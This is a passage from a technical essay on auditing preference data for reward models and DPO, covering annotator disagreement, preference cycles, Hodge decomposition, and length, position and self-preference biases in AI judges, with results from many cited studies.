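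Both definitions assume a single true reward, so neither accounts for two people who sincerely want different things. Im and Li also prove nearly the same guarantees for both kinds of noise, once they convert uncertainty into an equivalent error rate. A trained model's performance therefore may not show which kind of noise was in its data.

### Inferring the rules each annotator follows

A different approach looks for a pattern in each annotator's labels separately. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues do this for safety labels. They convert each conversation into a list of features, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". They then fit a short set of rules to each annotator's labels. Each rule marks a conversation unsafe if it contains a certain combination of features. Comparing two annotators' rules shows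 where their standards differ.

To check the method, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. The fitted rules recovered the difference. Their reported accuracy of more than 80 per cent also comes from AI judges' labels, on which individual results ranged from 71 to 83 per cent.

They then applied the method to all 123 people who rated conversations in DICES-350 and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the model's reply was harmless. The instructions asked only about the reply, so the researchers call this a misunderstanding. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these cases to unclear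 instructions.

They also fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model replied kindly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values, but the two groups might also have read the word "safe" differently.

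The method finds consistent rules, but researchers must still decide what each rule means. An annotator who marks a conversation unsafe because of the user's message may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a model should refuse to continue such a conversation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, since clarifying an instruction can mean choosing whose values it follows. Rules are more useful for finding slips, because a label that breaks a rule the annotator usually follows is worth checking.

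Each annotator in DICES-350 labeled 350 conversations. Annotators in Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons each on average, spread over many subjects, so an auditor would probably have to fit rules to groups instead of individuals. Group rules can show that two groups differ, but they can't identify one person's mistake.

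## Intransitive preferences and why single pairs cannot reveal them

Intransitive preferences are another possible cause of misranked pairs. Preferences are intransitive if they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Reward models and DPO both give each response a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle because scores always put responses in order. After training, at least one pair in the cycle will therefore always lack a positive margin. An auditor who looks only at that pair can't tell that a cycle is the cause, because a cycle involves at least three responses.

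### Where cycles come from

One person's preferences can form a stable cycle because they weigh several qualities at once. Suppose response A to a medical question has 100 words and two small errors, B has 200 words and one error, and C has 300 words and none. An annotator prefers the shorter response unless the longer one has at least two fewer errors. She picks A over B and B over C because they are shorter, and C over A because it is more accurate. She applied the same rule each time and would probably make the same choices next week. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky on intransitive choices like these.

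A group can have a cycle even if each member is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. In the example about eating meat, let A be the response that calls it a personal choice, B one that recommends eating less meat, and C the one that calls it wrong. Three annotators rank them as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
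| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though no individual annotator's preferences do.

The cycle depends on annotator 3, who likes the compromise least, perhaps because it seems evasive. If this annotator preferred B to A, B would beat both other responses. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a majority cycle if the options lie on one scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. Two opposing camps can't produce one either, because the majority always sides with the larger camp. So people can be deeply divided over values without their votes forming a cycle.

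*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that when at least three people rank the responses according to a standard random model, the chance of a cycle quickly approaches one as the number of responses grows. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so under this assumption some cycle almost certainly exists. But this doesn't mean that a cycle is likely among the few responses in a dataset. If three people each rank three responses at random, they produce a cycle only one time in 18.

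The third source is an unreliable judge. An AI judge that always picks the response it reads first will choose A if it sees A before B, B if it sees B before C, and C if it sees C before A. Random slips also create cycles. If a judge has a consistent ranking but follows it on each comparison only with probability q, the chance that three comparisons form a cycle is

$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

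An annotator who answers by coin toss (q = 0.5) produces a cycle on 25 per cent of triples. An annotator who gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time produces a cycle on 16 per cent, even though her usual answers are consistent.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose a dataset contains one comparison each of A over B, B over C and C over A. Writing m for the margins, the Bradley-Terry loss is

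$$L = -\log\sigma(m_{AB}) - \log\sigma(m_{BC}) - \log\sigma(m_{CA})$$

Each margin is a difference between two scores, so the three must cancel:

$$m_{AB} + m_{BC} + m_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

A model can't raise one margin without lowering another, and lowering a margin increases the loss more than raising it by the same amount reduces it. With margins of 1, 1 and −2, the losses are 0.31, 0.31 and 2.13, a total of 2.75. With all three margins at zero, each loss is log 2, or 0.69, and the total is 2.08, which is the minimum. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score.

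Other voting patterns lead to exactly the same fit:

| Votes on A over B, B over C and C over A | Fitted margin | Average loss | Lowest loss if each margin were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% each (everyone has the same cycle) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 67% each (the three annotators above) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 50% each (an even split on every pair) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the last column differs, and an auditor can't fill it in from the model's scores, because zero margins could mean a shared cycle, a Condorcet cycle, an even split or complete indifference. The training record adds little, because DPO starts with every margin at zero. If these comparisons were the only data and the model could adjust each response separately, training on all three together would start at the optimum and stay there.

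In practice, the rest of the data will push the scores apart. Any strict ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, and which ones it gets wrong depends on chance and on the other comparisons. For example, if the dataset contains a second label for A over B, the best margins are 0.84 for A over B and −0.42 for each of the other two. The model then ranks the responses A, C, B, so an auditor would flag B over C and C over A but not A over B, although all three are equally part of the cycle.

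A misranked pair therefore can't show that there is a cycle. But if a model gives every labeled comparison between a prompt's responses a positive margin at the same checkpoint, those labels contain no cycle, because the model's scores put the responses in a consistent order. A model that gives each response one score can eventually memorize an ordinary wrong label, but it can't fit every label in a cycle, however long it trains. If a pair is still misranked after the model has fitted nearly everything else, it is worth checking whether the same pair also appears with the opposite label, or whether other comparisons complete a cycle.

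### Which datasets can contain a cycle

Finding a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt and comparisons that connect them in a loop. Many preference datasets don't have these:

| Form of the data | Example | Can one person or judge have a cycle? | Can the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt | HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2 | No | No |
| One judge scores each response | UltraFeedback | No | No |
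| Each person picks one favorite of four | Community Alignment | No | No |
| Each person ranks all responses | CoVal | No | Yes |
| Someone compares every pair separately | Most studies of AI judges | Yes | Yes |

Community Alignment records only each annotator's favorite response, and a single favorite can't form a cycle. Combining annotators can't produce a cycle either, because A then beats B whenever more people picked A than B, and those counts put the responses in order. The three annotators in the Condorcet example would each pick a different favorite, so the data would show a three-way tie.

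When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the absence of a cycle is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive. The dataset could even contain a cycle between kinds of response. Annotators might prefer short responses to detailed ones on some prompts, detailed ones to humorous ones on others, and humorous ones to short ones on the rest. A model that scores responses partly by style would have trouble fitting these labels, but an auditor would have to sort the responses by style to find the pattern.

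### Counting cycles against chance

The simplest test is to draw each response as a point and each comparison as an arrow, then count the triples whose arrows form a loop. Some loops will occur by chance, and the expected rate depends on how the comparisons were made. It is 25 per cent of triples if a coin flip decides each pair, but about 6 per cent if three people each rank the responses at random and the majority decides each pair.

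*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to graphic design. Two groups of five professional designers judged images that four text-to-image models had made from the same instructions. They used nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. Every designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned each designer's choices into a ranking. Because the test used these rankings, it could detect only majority cycles, not cycles in one designer's choices.

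If five people ranked four images at random, the majority preference would contain a cycle on 21.1 per cent of prompts. The observed rates were between 6.2 and 15.0 per cent, depending on the criterion. In total, 84 of 720 prompts had a cycle, compared with about 152 expected by chance. The rate was significantly below chance on four criteria and not above it on any. The researchers also sampled sushi rankings and film ratings with the same number of items and people, and found cycle rates of 10.7 and 14.6 per cent.

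Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual noise on top. They also rule out factions with incompatible tastes, which they expect to raise the cycle rate. That second conclusion is too strong, because factions don't always produce cycles. If four designers rank the images one way and the fifth ranks them in exactly the opposite order, the majority never has a cycle, and the average rank correlation between designers is 0.2, within the observed range of 0.10 to 0.22. The researchers did find one designer in each group who disagreed with the others more than anyone else did. An auditor looking for contested values could miss a consistent minority by relying on cycle counts.

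Majority cycles are also fragile in small panels. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so five people contribute at most ten votes to it. Each comparison needs at least three votes to win, so at least two of the three must be 3–2 splits. If one person in the majority on either of those pairs switches sides, the cycle disappears. Even with the individual votes, an auditor can't distinguish these pairs from other closely disputed ones without looking at the whole triple.

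### Splitting a ranking from a cycle

Counting loops ignores how strong each preference is. A Hodge decomposition, named after the mathematician W. V. D. Hodge, uses the strengths to split a set of comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a part that goes round in circles. Let s_ij be the log-odds that people prefer response i to response j. If the data cover all pairs of n responses, then

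$$s_{ij} = (f_i - f_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad f_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_{ij}$$

The score f_i is the response's average log-odds against all n responses, counting zero against itself, and c_ij is the cyclic part. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C with log-odds of 2 (88 per cent), and A to C with log-odds of only 1 (73 per cent). The scores are then 1, 0 and −1:

| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
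|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The squared values add up to 6 in the ranking column and 3 in the cyclic column, which together make the 9 in the log-odds column. By this measure, a third of the pattern is cyclic. The majority still has a clear order of A, B, C, but its preference for A over C is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. In the Condorcet example, each pair has log-odds of log 2, all the scores are zero, and the whole pattern is cyclic.

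With three responses, the cyclic part on each pair is a third of the total log-odds around the loop. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this total the cycle sum and use it to derive a minimum loss for any reward model. They also show that the problem can grow as a model improves. A model that can't distinguish two responses has to give them the same score, which reduces accuracy but also hides any cycle that runs through them. Once the model can distinguish them, the cycle is no longer hidden, and no set of scores can fit it.

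Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and MT-Bench, varying how much detail the model's representation of each item could hold. As the detail increased, the loss from confusing different items fell and the loss from inconsistent comparisons rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They prove a similar result for DPO. A cycle is therefore one possible reason when a larger model still misranks a pair. But their measure also picks up patterns like the one in the table, where the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

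Measuring the cyclic part requires many votes. If 17 people vote on each pair, about the number in CoVal, the log-odds of an even split have a standard error of about 0.5, so noise alone will produce a noticeable cyclic part. When a vote is unanimous, the log-odds are infinite and the auditor has to adjust them. An auditor should therefore compare the measured cyclic part with that from simulated votes by people who share a ranking, as in the counting test.

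### Models that are not limited to one score

Another approach is to train two models on the same comparisons, one that gives each response a score and one that can represent cycles, and see whether the second predicts held-out labels better. The most direct model of the second kind takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. It can learn any pattern, but it needs a separate prediction for every pair, and the order of the responses can affect the result.

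The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoids this by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow from the center of a circle, and the log-odds that i beats j are

$$s_{ij} = \ell_i\,\ell_j\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where ℓ is an arrow's length and θ its angle. If A, B and C have arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70 per cent. On artificial data with cycles, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

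Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine the two kinds of model by adding an ordinary score to the arrows, following the same split into a ranking part and a cyclic part. To test this, they took prompts from UltraFeedback with four responses each and constructed preferences in which one response beats the other three, and those three form a cycle. The models' accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 per cent as they identified the best response, then to 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. A model that has learned the best response but guesses on the cycle gets three of the six pairs right and half of the other three, which is 75 per cent. So even a model that can represent cycles may learn them late, and an auditor watching its training would see the same delay as for other difficult pairs.

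On real preferences, the extra flexibility has made little difference. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. The Bradley-Terry version scored 70.1 per cent, the general preference model 69.7 or 70.1 depending on its size, and the combined model 70.7 or 71.0. These scores are only weak evidence that cycles are rare in human preferences, because picking the best response doesn't test whether the others form a cycle. An auditor also can't treat the arrows as a clean measure of cycles. Under the researchers' theory the arrows should average out to zero, but in one trained model they did not, and the researchers acknowledge that the arrows may have captured part of the ranking as well.

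In TASTE, a model that reads both images together predicted 61.1 per cent of the designers' held-out choices correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent for the best model that scored each image separately. Its advantage came mainly from the 3–2 splits, where accuracy rose from 55.8 to 60.2 per cent. Cycles would produce an improvement on such pairs, but nearly half of all pairs were 3–2 splits and only about 12 per cent of prompts had a cycle. The joint model may simply have been better at comparing details.

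If the data record who made each judgment, a model can also learn a separate ranking for each person. The majority's preferences may then form a cycle while each person's are consistent, which distinguishes Condorcet's paradox from one person's intransitive choices. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) learns separate rankings for language models that judge one another's responses against a written set of values, giving each judge its own weights for the qualities it considers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures and judged responses for kindness, their weights fell along a line from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

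### Cycles in the labels of AI judges

AI judges can compare every pair of responses cheaply and in both orders, so most of the direct evidence on cycles comes from them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses from groups of three language models, and averaged each judge's preferences over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0 per cent of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5 per cent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent in every group, close to the 25 per cent that random choices would produce.

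GPT-4-Turbo's rates don't require stable cycles. By the formula above, a judge with a fixed ranking would produce the same rates if it departed from that ranking at random on 4 to 9 per cent of comparisons. The order of the responses was clearly one cause of cycles, since they were more common on prompts where swapping the responses changed the judge's preference. But Xu, Ruis and colleagues also found cycles on prompts where swapping didn't change the preference, and suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. When they averaged preferences over all prompts to compare whole models, the cycles disappeared.

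In the same study, asking a judge to reason before answering reduced the influence of order but increased the number of intransitive preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more intransitivity with reasoning, even though accuracy improved. It reports less intransitivity for GPT-4o than for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

In EigenBench, a different form of reasoning worked better. Chang and colleagues had five small models judge pairs of responses with and without a separate step in which the judge first wrote about each response individually. Order bias here is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same position, first or second, after the responses had swapped places:

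| Judge | Cycles, without the step | Order bias, without | Cycles, with the step | Order bias, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11% | 42% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 21% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 7% | 27% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15% | 45% | 5% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 27% | 3% | 19% |

The two judges with the strongest order bias also had the most cycles, and the extra step reduced both for every judge. This suggests many of the cycles came from unreliable judging rather than from a stable way of weighing different qualities.

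Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) controlled for order more strictly in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four AI judges compare summaries that four language models had written of 200 news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. They kept a triple of summaries only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders of the summaries on all three pairs. In each of the eight combinations of judge and layout, between 117 and 365 of 800 triples passed. At most 1.7 per cent of those contained a cycle, and four combinations had none. The percentages correspond to 13 cycles among 2,032 triples in total.

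The filter probably also removes some real cycles, because it discards close comparisons, where a judge is more likely to weigh different qualities on different pairs. The samples are also small. Zarei and colleagues note that finding no cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 per cent. Still, the difference from the earlier rates suggests that an auditor who finds many cycles in an AI judge's labels should first repeat each comparison with the two options in the opposite order.

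Some developers use cycles to clean their data. *ELSPR* (2025) reconstructs the graph of comparisons to deal with intransitive labels in the data used to train AI judges. This makes sense when the cycles come from a judge's inconsistency, but the same procedure could discard sincere votes if it were applied to the combined votes of people who are each consistent. It would also miss any consistent bias. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle, because length puts the responses in order.

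## Why a biased judge can leave little trace

A judge that always picks the longer response may be as hard to detect from the training record as from a count of preference cycles. Models tend to learn simple patterns early, and a consistent bias can be such a pattern, so the pairs the judge labeled wrongly can be among the easiest in the dataset to learn. An audit for pairs that the model ranks against their labels, or ranks inconsistently during training, would miss these pairs and flag the exceptions to the bias, which may have the best labels.

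### Bias and random error

A judge is biased when a feature that should not decide its labels systematically influences them. An AI judge can favor longer responses (length bias), the response it reads first or second (position bias), or responses that it or a closely related model wrote (self-preference bias). Human annotators can be biased too, and much of the evidence on how models learn such biases comes from human labels.

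Let q stand for a response's quality, ℓ for its length in hundreds of words and b for the strength of a judge's length bias. A simple model of the judge is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

With b = 0, the judge still makes random errors. If the two responses differ in quality by 1, it picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, but taking the majority of many judgements would remove nearly all of these errors. With b = 2, it picks the worse response 73 per cent of the time if that response is 100 words longer. Taking the majority then increases the error rate, because the worse response wins almost every time.

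The expression inside the brackets is the difference between two scores, q_A + bℓ_A and q_B + bℓ_B. A reward model that adds a bonus for length can therefore fit the judge's labeling exactly.

Whether length should count at all is partly a judgment about what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favor detailed responses and some users explicitly ask for them. Part of b may therefore be a legitimate preference. To measure bias, an auditor needs a standard, such as the choices of careful annotators on the same pairs.

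### Ten pairs from a judge that favors length

Suppose a judge with b = 3.4 labels a large set of pairs in which one response is always 100 words longer than the other. In half of the pairs the longer response is better by 2 points, and in the other half the shorter one is. The judge picks the longer response almost every time in the first half and 80 per cent of the time in the second, which is nine times in ten overall. Ten typical pairs look like this:

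| Pairs | Judge's label | Better response | Probability on the label, model that has learned only length | Probability on the label, model that has learned length and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Longer | Longer | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 6 to 9 | Longer | Shorter | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Shorter | Shorter | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In pair 10, the longer response might give a dangerous dose of a medicine. This is the only pair that either model misranks, and its label is correct. The four wrong labels, on pairs 6 to 9, look well learned. If the model learns the length pattern in the first epoch and its probabilities then hold steady, variability is low for all ten pairs. A developer who reversed the flagged label would raise the number of wrong labels from four to five, and all ten labels would then favor the longer response.

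Across the whole set, 98 per cent of the labels that favor the shorter response are correct, compared with 55 per cent of those that favor the longer one. Labels that favor the shorter response are so reliable because this judge still responds to quality, and a shorter response usually has to be better to overcome the bias. If the judge ignored quality and picked the longer response nine times in ten, only half of the labels that favor the shorter one would be correct.

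### Why models learn the bias first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for classification. One of their examples is Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. A network can learn the background instead of the bird. If α is the share of examples in which the background matches the label, and β^s and β^c are the strengths of the background and the bird as signals, the theorem requires

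$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

When this holds, for a period at the start of training, every example that fits the shortcut has a positive expected margin and a loss below log 2, while every exception has a negative expected margin and a loss above log 2. In DPO, every pair starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

The factor 2α − 1 appears because the exceptions push the model the other way and cancel part of the shortcut's effect. If the shortcut works nine times in ten, the factor is 0.8, so the shortcut must be only 1.25 times as strong as the real signal. If it works six times in ten, the factor is 0.2, so the shortcut must be five times as strong.

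Real preference data are closer to the second case. In *RRM* (2024), the chosen response was the longer one in about 60 per cent of the pairs used to train a reward model. Singhal and colleagues found shares of 55.7 per cent in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD. Length is easy for a model to detect, while checking medical advice takes knowledge, so length might well be five times as strong a signal. But Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown quantities, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate whether a given preference dataset meets the condition. The proof also relies on a simplified theory of how neural networks train.

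The theorem poses a problem for audits. Fazla and Hashemi argue that the shortcut dominates any score that rises with the loss, including the average loss and the area under the margin, two measures an auditor might borrow from classification.

Earlier experiments show the same sequence. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), the loss on examples that fitted the bias fell quickly to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell. When the bias was harder to learn than the task, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. In a simulation in *Bias in Motion* (2024), a shortcut was right on 90 per cent of examples. The model first followed the shortcut almost perfectly, then switched to the true rule.

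Training on a biased judge's labels does less to push a model away from the bias. All the labels in Waterbirds are correct, so a network that learns to recognize the birds can fit every example, including the exceptions. In the ten invented pairs, a model that switched from length to quality would fit the label on pair 10 but not those on pairs 6 to 9. That would raise its training loss, so the bias should last longer than in the image experiments.

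The most direct evidence from preference data comes from Singhal and colleagues, who found that strong predictions, right or wrong, mostly follow length. When they sorted training pairs by average margin, the share in which the chosen response was longer rose steadily with the margin.

The reward models also exaggerated the pattern in the labels. On WebGPT, the correlation between a response's reward and its length was 0.72 among responses to the same prompt, although longer responses had won only 55.7 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers then removed the easy pairs and trained a new model on those with low confidence, about half the data. The correlation fell only to 0.67, and accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 58.8 per cent. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often lowered the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy was only 52.6 per cent. On RLCD, balancing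 hardly helped, leaving the correlation at 0.62.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues examined which pairs a reward model can rank only after training on them. They trained 25 small reward models on PRISM and another 25 on the balanced English part of Community Alignment, both of which contain human labels. Each model trained on a different selection of users, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from five. For each pair they calculated

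$$\text{CM} = \text{TM} - \text{TG}$$

TM is the average probability that models trained on a pair assign to its label, and TG is the average for models not trained on it. The pair's counterfactual memorization, CM, is TM minus TG. If TM is 0.95 and TG is 0.90, CM is 0.05, because the models could mostly predict the label from other pairs. If TM is 0.90 and TG is 0.20, CM is 0.70, because the models had to memorize the label.

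The memorization map has TM on the horizontal axis and TG on the vertical one. It shows whether a pair looks easy because it follows a general pattern or because the model has seen its label, which a map of confidence and variability doesn't show. Most pairs are in the top right corner, where both averages are high, and pairs with high CM are rare.

To explain where a pair falls on the map, they compared its two responses on 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotion, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then used a small network to predict the pair's position from these features, and a standard attribution method to estimate how much each one contributed. The features explained about a third to 63 per cent of the variation, depending on the measure and the dataset.

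The strength of the user's preference for the chosen response was one of the best predictors. In PRISM, TM rose steadily as the gap between a user's two scores grew, but TG hardly changed except at the extremes. The models memorized clear preferences that they could not predict in held-out data. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because memorization would be more useful for subtle or controversial comparisons. The training loss for PRISM may have contributed, since it favored a larger difference in reward when the user's scores were further apart. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and preference strength was still the best predictor. The researchers had to estimate it there from the choices of different users who had seen the same prompt.

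In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but they could evidently recognize their styles. They consistently favored some language models over others, in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user had preferred a disfavored model's response, the reward models did moderately worse on that pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they hadn't. A judge with a self-preference bias would create a similar regularity by rewarding its own style. This suggests a reward model could learn that style as easily as it learns length, though the study did not test self-preference.

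In Community Alignment, the models did badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, the group recruited almost entirely in the second wave. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, so the cause may be a difference in how the dataset's makers recruited or instructed the second wave.

Length had the effect the theory predicts. Held-out pairs were easier for the models when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and the models had to memorize pairs where it was shorter or simpler. The models also generalized well to responses that complied with a request, but had to memorize cases where a user preferred a refusal.

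Verhoeven and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into a small number of recurring features, to find what distinguishes the regions of the map. In PRISM, the pairs that were easy even when held out had long, neutral responses that did what the user asked. The pairs that the models learned only by memorizing had very short chosen responses, some only one word long. Pairs whose responses took a position on politically charged topics were in the middle region, where both averages were moderate. In Community Alignment, the regions were harder to tell apart, probably because a single model had written all the responses.

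An auditor who listed PRISM's worst-ranked held-out pairs would therefore find many pairs with brief answers before reaching the political ones. We would expect contested pairs in the middle region if users with opposing views label similar responses in opposite ways, since the best prediction is then a probability near 0.5. But pairs of nearly equal responses would end up there too. Verhoeven and colleagues call their reading of the regions tentative.

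The researchers also list several limitations. With only five held-out models per pair, the estimates of TG are noisy. The study held out users rather than individual pairs, so differences between people could be mistaken for differences between pairs, although most of the variation was within users. The results are associations and don't show what causes a model to memorize a pair. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave results similar to those from the main one-billion-parameter model, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters. They leave DPO and AI-labeled data to future work, so nobody has yet used a memorization map to test whether an AI judge's bias looks easy.

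### Intended and unintended features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares the features that developers want a reward model to learn with those it picks up by accident. The study used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant and an earlier version that had not yet been trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in the dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, which the data was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler" features.

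The researchers then compared texts with the same prompt to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward. Harmlessness, an intended feature, lowered the reward by 0.85 points before training on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points afterward. Eloquence, an unintended feature, still raised the reward after training, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

The later model still misranked 26 per cent of the pairs. Revel and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 Turbo, judging by helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human labels:

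| Ranking before and after training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equal in 73 per cent of all pairs, so these agreement rates can only describe the remaining 27 per cent. Among those, when a pair stayed misranked, it usually agreed with the reward model rather than the annotators. Some of these labels are probably mistakes. But the two models may also share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the annotators', as Revel and colleagues suggest. An auditor who asks an AI judge to confirm that the label on a misranked pair is wrong could therefore be confirming a bias that both models have.

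The reward model was also more likely to misrank a pair when the rejected text had attractive features, such as eloquence, or the chosen text had unattractive ones, such as sexually explicit content. These pairs are exceptions to what the reward model usually rewards. The label could be an error, or the annotator may have had a good reason to reject an eloquent answer.

### When a judge takes a side

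A biased judge can also hide a contested value by resolving it the same way each time. In *Diverging Preferences*, the AI judge picked a winner on MultiPref about as often when annotators diverged as when they agreed on one, and it did so on 76.0 per cent of the strongly disputed pairs. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when annotators diverged (57.3 per cent) than when they agreed on one (64.6 per cent), but it did so on 65.0 per cent of the strongly disputed pairs.

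Its choices also had a clear direction, since it favored complying responses over refusals by 68 to 18 per cent. When both responses refused, Zhang and colleagues found that it preferred some kinds of refusal to others:

| Feature of the refusal | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Suggests some other solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
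| States plainly that the model can't comply | 22% | 71% |

Suppose a developer used this judge to label the pairs that set compliance against refusal. Excluding ties, 79 per cent of the labels would favor compliance. A model that learned only this tendency would give the complying response a margin of about 1.3. About four in five pairs would look well learned, and the model would misrank the rest, where the judge chose the refusal. Although the annotators had diverged on every pair, the training record would look much like that of any common pattern with some exceptions.

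The tilt toward compliance may be even stronger elsewhere. On the 21 WildBench prompts where some models complied and others refused, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time. If preference labels were this consistent, an audit would have no exceptions to flag.

### Biases that do leave a trace

Some biases affect labels in ways that a model can't predict from the text. The main example is position bias, because a preference dataset usually doesn't record which response the judge read first. If the developer shuffles the order, the bias favors response A on some pairs and response B on others. Suppose a judge goes by position on 40 per cent of pairs and otherwise picks the better response. Half of the choices made by position will be wrong, so 20 per cent of all labels will be wrong. A good reward model will disagree with most of these wrong labels when the pairs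 are held out of training.

This is a realistic amount of noise. When the five small judges in EigenBench chose without first writing about each response, they picked the same position after the responses were swapped on 21 to 45 per cent of pairs. But careless clicks or evenly divided annotators would leave a similar trace, so the auditor can't identify the cause from the trace alone. If the developer recorded the order of the responses, the auditor can count how often the first one won. With 1,000 shuffled pairs and no position bias, that share should be within about three percentage points of 50 per cent.

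If the order of the responses isn't random, position bias can consistently favor one kind of response. For example, if a developer always shows the new model's response first, a judge's preference for the first position becomes a preference for the new model. The reward model can then fit the labels easily by learning to favor the new model's style.

A biased judge can leave more of a trace when its labels are mixed with labels from other sources. If a judge that favors long responses labels 90 per cent of a dataset and annotators label the rest, many of the annotators' votes for shorter responses will look like errors. Two judges with opposite biases would produce contradictory labels on similar pairs, much like two groups of people with different values. An auditor can see from the training record that labels conflict, but needs to know who or what produced them to explain why.

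### How to expose a consistent bias

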